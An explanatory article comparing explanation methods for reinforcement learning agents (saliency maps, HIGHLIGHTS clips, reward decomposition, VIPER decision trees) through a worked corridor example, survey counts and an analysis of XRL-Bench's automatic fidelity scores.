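# Comparing explanation methods in explainable reinforcement learning

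## What do explanation methods for reinforcement learning produce?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's workshop, and receives numerical rewards. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more of them. Modern agents usually store what they learn as numbers in a neural network, and reading those numbers doesn't tell people why the agent took a particular action. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) tries to make agents' behaviour understandable to people. Some of its tools come from the wider field of explainable AI, where researchers built them for classifiers (programs that label images or records). Others are specific to agents, because an agent makes a long series of decisions and the consequences of any one of them may appear much later.

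A developer's agent might keep grabbing a small prize nearby and never go for a large one further away. Running several explanation methods on it would give her very different kinds of output. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four well-known methods: saliency maps produce a coloured picture, HIGHLIGHTS a handful of short videos, reward decomposition a bar chart, and VIPER a decision tree, which is a diagram of if-then tests. What a reader can learn from each output depends on how the method computes it.

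### States, rewards and Q-values

At each step, the environment is in some state, which may be a short list of numbers (such as a cart's position and speed) or a whole screen image. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which may be zero. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

Training aims at the total reward over time, with later rewards counted for less. The discount factor, written $\gamma$ and set by the developer between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times its face value, two steps later $\gamma^2$ times, and so on. The Q-value of an action is the discounted total that follows, on average, if the agent takes that action now and keeps to its policy $\pi$ afterwards:

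$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r_1$ the reward for the action itself, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over chance. Many agents learn Q-values directly and always take the action with the highest Q-value. The value $V(s)$ is the same kind of total when the agent follows its policy from state $s$.

Changing the discount can change which action is best, as a constructed example shows. An agent is in a corridor of six cells, with a treasure worth 1 in the leftmost cell and a treasure worth 10 in the rightmost. It starts one step from the small treasure and four steps from the large one, and the run ends at the first treasure it reaches. With a discount of 0.99, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth $10\times0.99^3\approx9.70$. If the developer types 0.3 by mistake, going left is still worth 1, since the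 immediate reward isn't discounted, but going right is worth only $10\times0.3^3=0.27$. The agent then goes left, and because left is the correct choice under that discount, nothing in the training will reveal the mistake.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture of the agent's input that marks the parts which most influenced one decision. It is a local explanation, meaning that it explains only that decision. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made saliency maps for agents that play Atari games from the screen image. Their method alters a small patch of the screen and measures how much the agent's output changes.

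The damage is a local blur. For the frame $I_t$ at time $t$ and a pixel at position $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$I'_t=I_t+M_{ij}\odot(B_t-I_t)$$

where $B_t$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame (a Gaussian blur of width 3), $M_{ij}$ is a mask that peaks at the chosen pixel and fades out around it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original picture with one smudge. Greydanus and colleagues had a reason for smudging. Earlier researchers had pasted a grey square over the patch, which adds edges and colour that were never in the image. Others had used the network's gradient, the direction of small input changes that moves the output most, and that direction often leads to images the agent could never meet.

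The network then processes the clean and the smudged frame, and the saliency of the pixel is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, the raw scores the network gives each action before it turns them into probabilities. $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the current frame smudged. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because the maps came out sharper. They scored every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 by 80 input needed 256 smudges instead of 6,400, and enlarged the result to full size as a colour overlay. They made a second map the same way from the network's estimate of $V$, and coloured the policy map blue and the value map red.

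Readers need outside knowledge to interpret a saliency map, as one case from Greydanus and colleagues shows. Their agent for Pong, the table-tennis game, beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Watching it play, they guessed that it first lured the opponent into the lower part of the screen and then aimed high. The maps did not fit that guess, because the agent's own paddle lit up while it lined up the shot and the ball hardly did. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works because this opponent is entirely predictable. That may well be right, but the maps show only a bright paddle, and the rest of the explanation came from people who knew the game and how the opponent's program works.

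Other saliency maps come from gradients or from attention modules inside the network. Alternative ways to score the effect of altering part of the input, such as SARFA and the SHAP family, belong with the tests of fidelity.

### Behaviour clips

A global explanation covers an agent's behaviour as a whole. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) presents an algorithm of the same name that produces one by compiling a reel of the agent's key moments. The reel leaves out the dull stretches that make up most of an agent's behaviour, such as when a self-driving car is stuck in traffic for an hour.

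Picking the moments requires a measure of importance, and theirs is the gap between the best and the worst action in a state:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The gap is near zero when two city streets lead to the same arrival time. It is large at a motorway exit, because missing the exit means a long detour. The formula uses the agent's own Q-values, and this causes a problem in the corridor example.

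The algorithm runs the agent through simulations, 50 of them in the published experiment, and keeps a record of the last 40 states. At each step it computes the state's score, $I(s)$. It selects the state for the summary if the summary has fewer than five clips, or if the score is higher than the lowest one already there, in which case it removes the lowest-scoring clip. It saves the record ten states later, so each clip contains the selected state, up to 29 states before it and the ten after it. It then waits until 50 states have passed since the last selection before making another, which keeps clips from overlapping.

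Amir and Amir identified two weaknesses in their method. First, important moments tend to resemble one another, so five clips may show nearly the same scene five times. Their variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state scores higher. This leaves room for scenes that are less important but different. Second, the formula is sensitive to the number of possible actions. Its use of the worst action also causes trouble. On a cliff road, one option is always disastrous, so every metre counts as important even though the driver has no real decision to make. A later variant, which *I Don't Think So* (2021) adopts as its baseline, uses the gap between the best and second-best actions instead.

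### Reward decomposition

A Q-value is a single number, and it hides its ingredients. If a racing agent swerves, the number is the same whether the swerve gains ground or avoids a crash. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split it. The designer first names the types of reward, say fuel cost, crash penalty and landing bonus for a simulated moon lander. The total reward is then a sum over the types $c$, and so is the Q-value:

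$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c}R_c(s,a)\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

To explain why the agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, the method subtracts one set of parts from the other, type by type:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Each difference becomes a bar. Bars above zero are reasons for the agent's choice, and bars below zero are reasons against it. With ten reward types the chart gets crowded, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of positive bars whose total length exceeds that of all the negative bars. A matching set of negative bars shows why each of those positive bars is needed.

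Unlike a saliency map or a clip reel, this chart needs preparation. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Milani and colleagues, the designer splits the reward into parts before the agent starts learning. A developer whose agent learned from a single total reward has no parts to plot and would have to retrain it.

The training itself can also go wrong in a way that spoils the chart. An earlier algorithm called HRA updates each part as though the agent would go on to take the best actions for that reward type alone. In a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and a treasure chest, Juozapaitis and colleagues found its agent standing directly below the treasure and walking into a wall until the run timed out. Its gold component counted on collecting gold later, while its treasure component counted on the treasure, and no single course of action from there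 delivers both. The grid was small enough for them to work out the true parts exactly, and HRA's parts were far off. Their own algorithm first finds the action that is best for the total and then updates every part on the assumption that this action comes next:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+}),\qquad a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

The arrow means that training nudges the left side towards the right side, and $s'$ is the next state. They proved that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores its Q-values in a table. For agents with neural networks, they ran experiments, and in the grid the errors shrank nearly to zero.

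### Distilled decision trees

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that replaces an agent's neural network with a decision tree trained to imitate it. The tree applies if-then tests to the state and has an action at the end of every branch, so a person can in principle read it.

1. Let the trained network play a number of games and record each state with the action the network takes there.
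2. Add these pairs to a growing data set, then draw a new sample from it in which costly states appear more often.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard tree-fitting program.
4. Let the tree play, ask the network what it would have done in each state the tree reached, add those pairs, and repeat.
5. Keep the best tree of all the rounds.

Step 4 is there because an imperfect copy wanders into situations the original never meets, and the tree needs the right answers for those too. The weight in step 2 is

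$$\tilde{\ell}(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the most the agent could lose by choosing badly in state $s$. For an agent that always takes its best action, $V(s)$ equals the highest Q-value, and the weight is then exactly the importance score of HIGHLIGHTS. The clips and the tree look nothing alike, yet one quantity decides what both of them emphasise.

Bastani and colleagues built VIPER for verification, which means proving that a controller has some property in every state. Their trees, each under 1,000 nodes, scored perfectly on Atari Pong, a simplified Pong and a pole-balancing task. The Atari Pong tree used positions and speeds as inputs, since tests on raw pixels would mean little to a reader. On the simplified game, their checker found a starting position from which the tree loses, which a slightly longer paddle fixes. Trees with several hundred nodes are easy for a solver to handle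 but hard for a person to follow. VIPER's trees may also be larger than they need to be, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that they do not reach the best trade-off between size and performance.

### One fault, four artefacts

Back to the corridor. Call the four empty cells A, B, C and D from left to right, so that A is next to the small treasure, and let runs start in any of them. With the mistaken discount of 0.3, a fully trained agent has these Q-values:

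| Cell | Q of going left | Q of going right | Gap | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 | left |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | right |
| C | 0.27 | 3.00 | 2.73 | right |
| D | 0.90 | 10.00 | 9.10 | right |

With the developer's intended discount of 0.99, the agent would go right from every cell, so the fault shows only in cell A.

For the saliency map, we assume that the agent sees the corridor as an image, that its logits equal its Q-values, and that smudging a treasure drops the value of heading towards it to zero. In cell A, the small treasure then scores $\tfrac12\times1^2=0.5$ and the large one $\tfrac12\times0.27^2\approx0.04$. The developer sees a bright patch on the small treasure and almost nothing on the large one. She might wrongly conclude that the agent cannot see that far and inspect the image processing, which works correctly.

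The clips are worse because a developer who watches only the top two would see nothing wrong with the agent. HIGHLIGHTS ranks the cells by the gap column, so the top clip shows the agent in cell D collecting the treasure worth 10, and the second shows it in cell C on the way there. The wrong discount also distorts this ranking. Cell A comes third, but under the correct discount its gap would be 8.70 and the other three gaps about 0.20 each, which would put it first.

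Reward decomposition comes closest. With one reward type per treasure, the chart comparing left with right in cell A has a bar of +1.00 for the small treasure and a bar of −0.27 for the large one. A developer who remembers that the large treasure gives a reward of 10 will wonder why its bar is so small, and discounting is one possible reason. But the same two bars would appear if the discount were fine and the step from A to B crossed a trapdoor that ended the run, with no reward, about 97% of the time. Going left would then be sensible, and the agent would need no repair.

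VIPER would return a tree with a single test, which sends the agent left in cell A and right in every other cell. This tree describes the agent completely and accurately. It also rules out the possibility that someone entered the large treasure as 0.1 instead of 10, because the agent would then go left from all four cells. It does not determine the discount, since every value between about 0.10 and 0.46 produces the same tree.

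None of the four artefacts identifies the discount as the cause. The discount is a training setting that affects every Q-value, whereas the artefacts consist of pixels, scenes, reward types and tests on the state. The developer has to supply the hypothesis herself and then use the artefact to check it. The example suits none of the four, so it doesn't show that they are useless. If part of the screen had had no effect on the network's output, the saliency map might have revealed the fault at once. Setting the discount too low is still a realistic mistake, and Rachum and colleagues include a discount of 0.3 among the faults they plan to plant in their repair benchmark.

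### How many kinds there are

The four artefacts date from 2017 to 2019, and they cover only part of what the field now produces. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, worked through twelve earlier surveys and the papers around them, up to the year 2024, and sorted more than 250 papers by what each method explains and how. His counts, regrouped by what the reader gets, run as follows (some papers appear under more than one kind):

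| What the reader gets | Papers |
|---|---|
| A readable policy: tree, rules, graph, equation or program | 88 |
| Feature importance for one action, including 32 papers on saliency maps | 54 |
| A readable model of the environment | 49 |
| Expected outcomes of an action, including 8 papers on reward decomposition and 5 on causal models | 31 |
| A summary of the policy, including 13 papers on sequences such as HIGHLIGHTS clips | 29 |
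| An explanation of one stretch of behaviour | 13 |
| Visual tools for inspecting the agent | 10 |

The counts measure how much research each kind has received, not how well it works. Decision trees are the most common form of readable policy, with 27 papers, 17 of which fit the tree to an already trained policy, as VIPER does. Surveys also classify the methods differently. Milani and colleagues sort them by whether they deal with input features, with the learning process and environment, or with the policy as a whole. Other surveys separate local from global explanations, or methods that explain a trained agent from agents that are readable by design.

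Some less common kinds of explanation, such as causal graphs and logic rules, look quite different from the four above. A causal graph has boxes for state features, actions and outcomes, and arrows to show what influences what. Researchers wrote the early graphs by hand and later learned them from the agent's experience. Logic rules state when the agent takes an action, for instance that it picks up a block if the block is clear and the gripper is empty. Saulières found eight papers that write policies as logic rules.

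Methods that generate text explanations have recently grown quickly in number. Older systems filled in sentence templates. *From Actions to Words* (2025) summarises the whole policy in prose and uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study. Rachum and colleagues describe a 2026 method called AXIS, in which a language model asks a simulator what-if questions and then explains the agent's action in writing.

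Explanations can also consist of training data. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains answers from language models trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. A reward model learns from these comparisons which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. To find the comparisons responsible for an answer's high score, the method searches for those closest to the answer in the reward model's internal features. If even the closest comparison is far away, the explanation may be inaccurate. A blend of several comparisons can match the answer better, but more than one blend may fit, so the same answer can have several equally good explanations.

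The number of explanation methods keeps growing, but comparisons between them remain uncommon. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method in the field.

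## Why can't a map, a clip, a decomposition and a tree be scored side by side?

A researcher can compare two decision trees by counting their nodes and measuring how well each one plays. There is no equally simple way to compare a tree with a video clip, as the small corridor example shows. Its agent, trained with a mistaken discount of 0.3, takes the small treasure from cell A and heads for the large one from cells B, C and D.

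### Different questions, different scope

Each artefact suits a different question. The map shows what the agent's choice depends on, the clips show what it does when a lot is at stake, the decomposition shows what it expects to gain, and the tree shows which way it goes in every cell.

Scoring all four requires asking readers a question, and the choice of question largely determines which explanation scores best. If the question is which way the agent moves in cell A, readers can take the answer straight from the tree, and nearly as easily from the chart, whose bars add up to 0.73 in favour of left. The map gives them a hint, but the top two clips don't help because the agent never passes through cell A in either. If the question is how much the large treasure is worth to the agent from cell A, only the chart contains the figure, 0.27.

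Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem with tasks for human readers. If readers have to predict the agent's next action, the explanation can't mention that action, but some methods need to mention it. If readers have to work out what change in the state would make the agent act differently, a counterfactual explanation gives them the answer, because it describes such a change.

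The explanations also differ in scope, since the map and the chart cover one decision while the clips and the tree cover the whole policy. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need local explanations to justify a particular decision, such as a refused loan, and global ones to look for bias or to do science. A scorer could try to match the scopes by giving readers one saliency map per cell. Four maps cover the corridor, but an Atari game has far too many screens, so someone would have to choose a sample. HIGHLIGHTS is a method for choosing informative moments, so the score would partly measure how well the screens were chosen.

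Cutting the tree down to cell A is no better, since it throws away the other three cells. Global explanations also have gaps. Milani and colleagues point out that importance scores favour extreme moments, and in a complex environment these may lie so far apart that a viewer can't see how they fit together.

### Different objects

The four artefacts describe different objects, so "correct" means something different for each. A saliency map describes how sensitive the network's output is to its input. A clip records the agent's behaviour. A decomposition chart shows the agent's own estimates of future reward, which may be wrong. A distilled tree is a substitute policy, and Milani and colleagues stress that the reader is looking at an approximation of the original.

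Suppose training had left an error in the network, so that the agent in cell D valued the large treasure at 5 instead of 10. The chart would have a bar of 5, which accurately shows the agent's estimate but is a wrong forecast of the reward. A clip of the same moment would show the agent collecting 10.

Researchers usually call an explanation's correctness its "fidelity", and they compute it in very different ways. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes two. For a readable policy, researchers measure how far its decisions are from the original network's. For an explanation added afterwards, they can change the agent's actions in the states that the explanation marks as significant and measure how much the total reward changes.

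In the corridor, the tree agrees with the network in all four cells, so the distance is zero, the best possible result. HIGHLIGHTS ranks cell D as the most important. If we force the agent to go left there once, it steps back to C, turns round and still collects the 10, so the undiscounted reward changes by zero, the worst possible result on this version of fidelity. (In cell A, one forced step to the right would raise the reward from 1 to 10.) A table could list both zeros in the same "fidelity" column.

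### Effort

Some artefacts take much longer to read than others. The corridor tree has one test and the chart has two bars, but in a real game five HIGHLIGHTS clips contain 200 recorded states, and a VIPER tree may have several hundred nodes. A rule such as "shorter is better" needs a common unit. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic unit of an explanation a cognitive chunk. They ask, but don't answer, whether people can handle different kinds of chunk in similar quantities, since a prototype (a complete example, roughly like a clip) can hold much more information than a single feature. They also expect the answer to vary with expertise, because experts may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know.

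Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring how long readers take as a stand-in for their effort, but warn that these times are very noisy. A short test may also be unfair to some methods. According to Milani and colleagues, certain readable policies take a lot of effort at first and are worthwhile only if the reader will use them for a long time.

### No answer key

Nobody has labelled agents' decisions with the correct explanations, so researchers can't score explanations the way they score an image classifier, by comparing its output with human labels. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of automatic tests, defines fidelity as an explanation's correlation with the agent's actual rationale, but a neural network has no written rationale, so every such test has to use a substitute.

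Even in the corridor, where we planted the fault ourselves, the question "why does the agent go left from cell A?" has several true answers. One is that the agent values the small treasure at 1 and the large one at 0.27. Another is that the discount is 0.3, and a third is that the developer mistyped a setting.

Which of these belongs on the answer key depends on who is asking. Rachum and colleagues distinguish developers, who want to know why their agent fails, from end users, who want to know whether they can trust it, and regulators, who want accountability. The developer needs to know about the discount. A user who only wants the large treasure is better off with the tree, because it shows that she shouldn't start the agent in cell A. A regulator might care most about the typing error and who should have caught it.

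Partial answer keys exist for simple environments, such as the small grid in which Juozapaitis and colleagues checked their charts. For trees, Milani and colleagues suggest environments such as pole balancing, where a tree can represent the best possible policy and researchers can see whether a method finds it. Each of these keys works for only one type of artefact. Some questions may have no answer key. For example, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for determining an agent's true sub-goal, meaning what it is trying to achieve over its next few actions.

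### Where the common measures stop working

Qing and colleagues conclude that current objective measures apply only to specific types of explanation, and the table below supports this. A masking test hides the inputs that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the agent's output changes. Return is the total reward collected when the explanation is used to play the game. Coverage is the share of the agent's distinct situations that a summary includes.

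| Measure | Saliency map | Behaviour clips | Reward decomposition | Distilled decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking test | Defined | Undefined: clips mark moments, not inputs | Undefined: bars stand for reward types, not inputs | Defined only after converting the tree into a ranking of inputs |
| Return | Undefined | Undefined without a rule for states that the clips leave out | Trivial: the parts add up to the agent's own Q-values | Defined |
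| Tree size | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Defined |
| Coverage of a summary | Undefined: one decision | Defined | Undefined: one decision | Trivial: the tree has an action for every state |
| Readers' prediction accuracy | Defined | Defined | Defined, but the chart may give away the answer | Defined, but readers can run the tree by hand |

Only the last row applies to all four artefacts. It is also the only one that needs readers, and whoever sets the questions can favour one artefact over another.

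### Converting everything to one format

One apparent solution is to convert every artefact into feature importances, numbers that rate how much each input matters. The masking test would then apply to all of them.

The corridor tree shows what gets lost. Its only test is on the agent's position, so position gets all the importance. Swapping the tree's two actions makes it send the agent right in cell A and left in the other three cells. The new tree is wrong in every cell, but its feature importances are identical. A score based on importances would therefore be the same for both trees, although any reader could tell them apart.

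The other artefacts also lose information when converted. Turning the chart's bars of +1.00 and −0.27 into importances of 79% and 21% removes the signs, which show that the large treasure is a reason against going left. In a moon lander, a bar for fuel cost may not correspond to any single input. For clips, a scorer could compute a saliency map for every frame, but that would evaluate the maps rather than the choice of moments, which is what HIGHLIGHTS contributes. The resulting scores are valid for the converted versions, but not for the explanations the reader would have received.

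Evaluation frameworks tend to favour feature-attribution methods. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticises two general frameworks for concentrating on these methods and ignoring other aspects of a policy, such as how well it generalises and how several agents coordinate.

### What counts as understanding

If no property of the artefacts themselves will do, the alternative is to measure what a reader can do with them. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels:

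- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people on a simplified task. They might predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or pick the better of two explanations.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, and scores a formal property such as sparsity in place of the quality of the explanation.

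Every row of the table except the last is functionally grounded. At the other two levels, evaluators measure the reader's performance, so they can calculate the score the same way whatever the format of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large matrix, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance in the cells, that researchers could use to predict which methods would suit a new task. They admit it would be expensive, because each cell needs its own evaluation in a real application.

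Milani and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of benchmark. A type-based benchmark compares explanations of one type, such as trees, in standard environments with common metrics. An objective-based benchmark sets a task and accepts explanations of any type. Only the second kind could compare a tree with a clip. They want people involved in both kinds, but only 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed included a user study.

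Choosing a task also means taking a position on what understanding is. Rachum and colleagues read each evaluation practice as implying a definition. Under satisfaction ratings, people understand if enough of them feel that they do. Under fidelity measures, understanding means having a simpler model with similar results, and under prediction tests it means being able to predict the outputs. Rachum and colleagues propose a repair benchmark, based on the idea that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks.

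In the corridor, the best method depends on which of these definitions is used. The clips may well satisfy a developer, since the top two show a competent agent. The tree does best on fidelity and prediction, and the chart gives the best clue for the repair.

Repair is an imperfect test too, because a developer could fix an agent by resetting every training setting to its default, without learning anything about the agent. Rachum and colleagues concede that a method might raise their score without improving understanding, and that explanations have other purposes, such as calibrating trust.

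### When scores within one type are enough

Many people never need to compare a tree with a clip. An engineer who must prove that a controller is safe in every state needs something a solver can check, so she will choose among trees or similar policies, which she can sensibly compare by size and return. Circumstances often narrow the choice too. Reward decomposition, for example, has to be set up before training.

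Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. If researchers claim only to optimise a known class of models better, functional scores are the right test, and requiring a user study would waste money. They also accept such scores when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Saulières designed his taxonomy partly to make it easier to compare methods that explain the same target.

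This is a good defence of tree size as a way to compare trees. But it assumes someone has already shown that the class of models, or the property being scored, helps people, a condition Doshi-Velez and Kim state. It also doesn't help the developer in the corridor, who has a misbehaving agent and hasn't yet decided which kind of explanation to try.

### What a common scale has to fix

To compare different types of explanation for her, an evaluator must first choose a task whose answer can be checked and isn't simply contained in any of the explanations. The result will hold for that task, but not necessarily for others. Rachum and colleagues expect that even when the task is repair, different methods will help with different faults, so there is no single ranking.

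A fair comparison needs the same readers for every method, or at least readers from the same group, because a chart that is obvious to a reinforcement learning researcher may baffle a user. Readers also need the same amount of time or number of queries with each method. A developer with one query is better off with the tree, since one saliency map covers only one cell. With unlimited queries, she could run reward decomposition in all four cells and learn the agent's entire policy and the reasons for each move.

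The last requirement is a baseline. Rachum and colleagues plan to subtract the score of a reader who has no explanation method, so that the reader's own skill doesn't raise the method's score. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a more demanding comparison, with explanations written by people. In the corridor, even the no-explanation baseline is hard to beat, because a developer who starts the agent once in each cell will see it take the wrong treasure from cell A. A method deserves credit only for what she learns from it beyond that.

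## Can automatic fidelity scores put them on one scale?

A program can compute a fidelity score without human readers by disturbing the agent's input, or running a copy of the agent's policy, and checking whether the explanation matches what happens. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues at the games company NetEase released *XRL-Bench*, which they describe as the first unified framework for comparing explanation methods for agents. It scores only explanations that give feature importances, such as saliency maps.

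### Six environments and seven methods

In four of the environments, the state is a list of numbers. Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, has 4 numbers and 2 actions. Lunar Lander has 8 numbers and 4 actions, Flappy Bird has 12 and 2, and Dunk City Dynasty, NetEase's basketball game, has 520 and 52. In the other two, the Atari games Breakout and Pong, the state is an image. Xiong and colleagues trained an agent for each environment, recorded between 3,776 and 219,392 of its decisions, and explained them with seven methods, or five when the state was an image.

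Three of the seven belong to the SHAP family, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose a network's output is 0 when it knows neither of its two inputs, 6 when it knows only the pole's tilt, 2 when it knows only the cart's position, and 10 when it knows both. Tilt adds 6 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. Position adds 2 or 4 and gets 3. The two values sum to the full output of 10. With many inputs there are too many orderings to try, so each method takes a shortcut:

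- DeepSHAP passes the contributions backwards through the network's layers.
- GradientSHAP averages the network's gradients between a blank input and the real one. Integrated Gradients, a close relative outside the family, adds them up along a path between the two.
- TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduce, trains a collection of decision trees to imitate the agent and computes the Shapley values of the trees.

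TabularLIME makes many altered copies of one state and fits a simple model to the agent's outputs for them, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the importance scores. Perturbation Saliency is the smudging method of Greydanus and colleagues.

The seventh method, SARFA, tries to separate inputs that affect the agent's choice from inputs that affect everything. It turns the Q-values into probabilities $P$ and compares the original state $s$ with an altered state $s'$, for the chosen action $a$:

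$$\Delta p=P(s,a)-P(s',a),\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{KL}},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

KL measures how far the probabilities of the other actions have shifted relative to one another, so $K$ is 1 if they haven't shifted. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 1 and 1. Hiding one object lowers all three by 1, and hiding another lowers only the first by 1. The formula of Greydanus and colleagues scores the two objects 1.5 and 0.5. SARFA scores them 0 and 0.39. The first object gets 0 because hiding it doesn't change the agent's preferences.

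### Five scores

A small example shows how the scores work. An agent computes $f=5\times\text{tilt}-\text{position}$ and pushes right if $f$ is positive and left if it is negative. When the tilt is 1 and the position is 2, $f$ is 3, so the agent pushes right. One explanation ranks tilt as the most important feature, and another ranks position first.

AIM replaces the $k$ most important features with a reference value, usually zero, and AUM does the same with the $k$ least important. Each is the share of the $N$ recorded states in which the agent still picks the same action:

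$$\mathrm{AIM}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbb{1}\{a(x_{\text{top }k\to 0})=a(x)\}\qquad \mathrm{AUM}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbb{1}\{a(x_{\text{bottom }k\to 0})=a(x)\}$$

(The text of the paper describes AUM as a disparity, but its tables treat high values as good, which makes sense only for agreement.) PGI and PGU add a little random noise instead, to the top or bottom $k$ features, and measure the average change in the network's output:

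$$\mathrm{PGI}_k=\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-f(x'_{\text{top }k})|\qquad \mathrm{PGU}_k=\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-f(x'_{\text{bottom }k})|$$

With $k=1$ and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the two explanations score as follows.

| Score | Better | Tilt ranked first | Position ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Lower | 0 | 1 |
| AUM | Higher | 1 | 0 |
| PGI | Higher | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| PGU | Lower | 0.08 | 0.40 |

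All four give a better score to the explanation that ranks tilt first, which is correct because the agent weights tilt five times as heavily. The benchmark repeats the calculation for every $k$ and reports the area under the resulting curve.

The fifth score, Relative Input Stability (RIS), measures how much the explanation $e_x$ changes when the input $x$ changes slightly:

$$\mathrm{RIS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert (e_x-e_{x'})/e_x\right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert (x-x')/x\right\rVert,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

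Here $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs, the divisions are feature by feature, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a 1% change in tilt moves the importances from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.76 and 0.24, they change by 5% and 20%. The combined length of those changes is 0.206, and dividing it by the 1% change in tilt gives a ratio of about 21. Lower is better, but a method that returned the same importances for every state would get a perfect 0, so a good RIS means little without good fidelity scores.

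### The rankings disagree

The table below ranks the seven methods on Lunar Lander, using the published scores.

| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GradientSHAP | 3= | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3= | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| TabularLIME | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Perturbation Saliency | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
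| SARFA | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Xiong and colleagues emphasise that TabularSHAP came first in seven of the eight AIM and AUM comparisons across the four numerical environments. But for Lunar Lander, a developer who went by PGI would choose TabularLIME, which ranks fifth on AIM. Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's middling PGI to the uncertainty that random noise introduces. A simpler reason may be that AIM and AUM check the agent's actions, which TabularSHAP's trees learn to copy, whereas PGI checks the size of the network's output, which the trees are not trained on.

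Some scores are worse than their ranks suggest. On Lunar Lander, SARFA and Perturbation Saliency both have a lower PGI than PGU, so noise in the features they ranked as important changed the output less than noise in the features they ranked as unimportant. On Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, six of the seven methods have a higher AIM than AUM, which is also the reverse of what a good explanation should produce. In Pong, all five image methods have an AUM between 0.148 and 0.169. If we read the area as the average share of the agent's choices that stay the same, that is about what random guessing among Pong's six actions would achieve (0.167). Blacking out even the least important pixels seems to have disrupted the agent's choices so much that the test could hardly separate good maps from bad ones. The tables include no randomly generated explanation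 as a baseline.

Raw PGI values also can't be compared between environments, because PGI is in the units of the network's output. If the agent in the example computed $50\times\text{tilt}-10\times\text{position}$, it would take the same actions, and its PGI would be 4.0 instead of 0.40. The worst PGI on Lunar Lander (4.847) is about seven times the best on Cart Pole (0.655), but that doesn't make the lander's explanation seven times as good.

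The benchmark also scores each method twice, once with features ranked by absolute importance and once by signed importance, and keeps the better result. If three features have importances of +3, −4 and +1, the top feature is the second by absolute importance and the first by signed importance. SARFA and Perturbation Saliency only produce positive values, so their two rankings are identical and only the other five methods can benefit from the choice.

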